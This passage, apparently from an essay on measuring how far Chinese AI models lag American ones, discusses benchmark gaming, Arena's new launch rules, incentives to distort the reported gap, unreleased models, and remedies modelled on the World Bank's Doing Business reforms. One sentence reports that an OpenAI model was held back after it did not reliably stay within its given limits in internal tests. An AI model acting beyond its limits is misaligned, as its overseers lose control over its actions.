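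That habit suggests that Moonshot trained K3 heavily on automatically scored tasks, but it does not show that K3 had seen any test's answers. Opus 4.6 was about five months old when K3 came out, so LatchBio's result agrees with the Epoch Capabilities Index's early estimate of five to six months. K3 also led every open-weight model in independent tests, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. K3 was probably very good, but not quite as good as Moonshot's own chart of 35 benchmarks suggests at first glance.

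### What Arena changed

Arena has since tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy of 30 April 2026, requires a company that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena marks a score as preliminary when the votes came in before release, and keeps a public list of retired models. These rules would have stopped Meta from listing a special version of Maverick. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also drops a sentence that let companies choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

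Companies may still test several versions in private, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity, and they may withdraw a version before Arena finishes testing it. Singh and colleagues recommended five changes, including a ban on hiding scores and a cap on private versions. Arena has clearly adopted only one of them, the public list of retired models.

### One true lag, reported as three months or eight

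Companies and governments have reasons to make a published gap look larger or smaller than it is. A leader may hide its strength because it fears theft or does not want to provoke its rival into a faster programme, or it may show its strength off to convince the rival that catching up is hopeless. A follower may play down its progress to avoid tighter export controls, or exaggerate it to attract investors and customers. In July the blogger thezvi relayed a Bloomberg report that Moonshot planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months, which would give it a good reason to look strong.

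A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a Chinese model is really six months behind. Someone who publishes the gap can shift the figure by d months, gaining g points for every month of shift in the direction they prefer. The shift also costs d² points, because large distortions are more likely to come to light and embarrass whoever made them. The payoff is

g × d − d².

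In the table, those who want the gap to look small gain 6 points a month, and those who want it to look large gain 4.

| Reported gap | Payoff if a small gap is useful | Payoff if a large gap is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 | −32 |
| 3 months | 9 | −21 |
| 6 months (the truth) | 0 | 0 |
| 8 months | −16 | 4 |
| 10 months | −40 | 0 |

A Chinese company looking for investors would report a three-month gap, and so would an American company afraid of theft. A Chinese company afraid of export controls would report eight months, and so would an American government hoping to discourage its rival. If a Chinese company cared about both investors and export controls, the two motives would partly cancel out and it would report five months.

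Companies can make their models look more capable without lying, by choosing which tests to publish. For example, DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of two months, while CAISI's implied eight. Not every company acts on this incentive, however. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the best American models.

In this example the best shift is always g/2. If the penalty for distortion were three times as large, the best shift would be g/6, and the reported gap would be five months or about six and two-thirds. Cutting the gain to a third would have the same effect. Reported figures would therefore be more accurate if distortion were easier to detect or if the figures mattered less. Distortion is easy to detect in open-weight models, so it is likely to be largest for models that nobody outside the company can use.

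A single published number also stops people from telling different audiences different things. Without one, a company could tell investors three months and a trade ministry eight months, and neither would necessarily find out.

### Models that the trackers miss

Most trackers score only the models they can access. Arena's current policy limits its ranking to models generally available to "the global public", so it would leave out a model offered only to selected customers, or one that a Chinese company offered only in China. This is a sensible rule for a product guide, but it makes Arena a poor measure of a country's AI capability.

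A 2026 ranking limited to publicly released models would omit two major American frontier models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and in September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the OpenAI model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

The effect on the capability lag depends on how long each side waits between finishing a model and releasing it:

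measured lag = true lag + Chinese delay − American delay.

Suppose China's true lag behind the United States is eight months, and companies in both countries release their models one month after finishing them. The trackers will correctly report eight months. If American companies then start spending four months on safety work before release, the trackers will report five, although China has not gained any ground. Someone reading only the chart would think China was catching up fast, and might conclude that the delay had become too risky for the United States. The added safety work would then increase race pressure through an indicator meant to reduce it.

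A strong unreleased Chinese model would have the opposite effect, making the measured lag too long, but much less is known about how long Chinese companies hold their models back. Governments can learn more than the public about models developed in their own countries, as when CAISI tested a version of Mythos Preview. American officials therefore know more about the American frontier than Chinese officials do, and Chinese officials probably know more about China's. Published estimates of the lag should at least say that they compare released models, and list any stronger models known to exist.

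### Remedies and their costs

Setting the method in advance would have prevented one of the abuses at the World Bank. In the 2020 edition, Djankov brought forward a change to the method after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The team normally announced such changes a year ahead, but when the lawyers asked for the rule, nobody could produce it in writing. Machen and colleagues therefore recommended formal, written procedures. For AI, the drawback is that a set of tests chosen today might not distinguish the best models next year. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 already tie on one of CAISI's mathematics contests. An indicator's producer could announce each change one edition ahead, but updates would then be slower.

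Held-out questions don't stop a company from tuning a model to the kind of answer a test rewards. Meta did this with Arena's voters, even though they write new questions every day. Holding questions back also conflicts with another of the lawyers' recommendations, letting outside researchers check the underlying data. Publishing each set of questions after one use would be costly, but it would keep the questions secret until the test and let researchers check the data afterward.

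Using several independent producers makes pressure on any one of them less effective. But a manipulated figure could still dominate the news. Doing Business had at least seven rivals, yet between 2010 and 2017 it got 65% of the media mentions that Doshi and colleagues counted, more than all the others together. AI trackers that share Epoch's data are also only partly independent. With many producers, each government can quote whichever one it likes best, though this is less harmful than relying on a single figure that someone has secretly changed.

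China's seven places came from less than one point of score, and uncertainty ranges would have shown how trivial they were. On Arena, the ranges around the two identical copies correctly showed that the 17-point difference should not be taken seriously. However, newspapers often leave ranges out, and a manipulator can move a figure within its range without ever being provably wrong. The Bank's staff chose points on which experts disagreed for much the same reason. Ranges are therefore safest when the producer has fixed the method in advance and cannot choose where in the range the published figure falls.

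The last remedy is to avoid attaching automatic consequences to the indicator. The US government's Millennium Challenge Corporation used parts of Doing Business to decide which countries got development aid, which gave poor countries a direct financial reason to care about their scores. An AI indicator that triggered export controls at a particular lag would give Chinese companies a similar reason to keep the reported lag from triggering them. But the investors in the experiment reacted to a bad rank even without a formal rule, and officials would react to a bad AI score too. Governments can't easily promise to ignore a figure they find useful, and if they ignored it completely, there would be little point in publishing it.

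Producers can more easily keep the people who calculate the figure away from those who want a particular answer. Machen and colleagues advised the Bank not to show the rankings to anyone outside the team until the report was final, and to protect the team from senior managers and from colleagues who sold advice. If Kim's aides had first seen the 2018 edition in print, they could have complained about 85th place but not changed it. However, governments would then find mistakes only after publication. A producer could reduce this problem by letting each government check its own raw data beforehand, without seeing its rank or anyone else's data.
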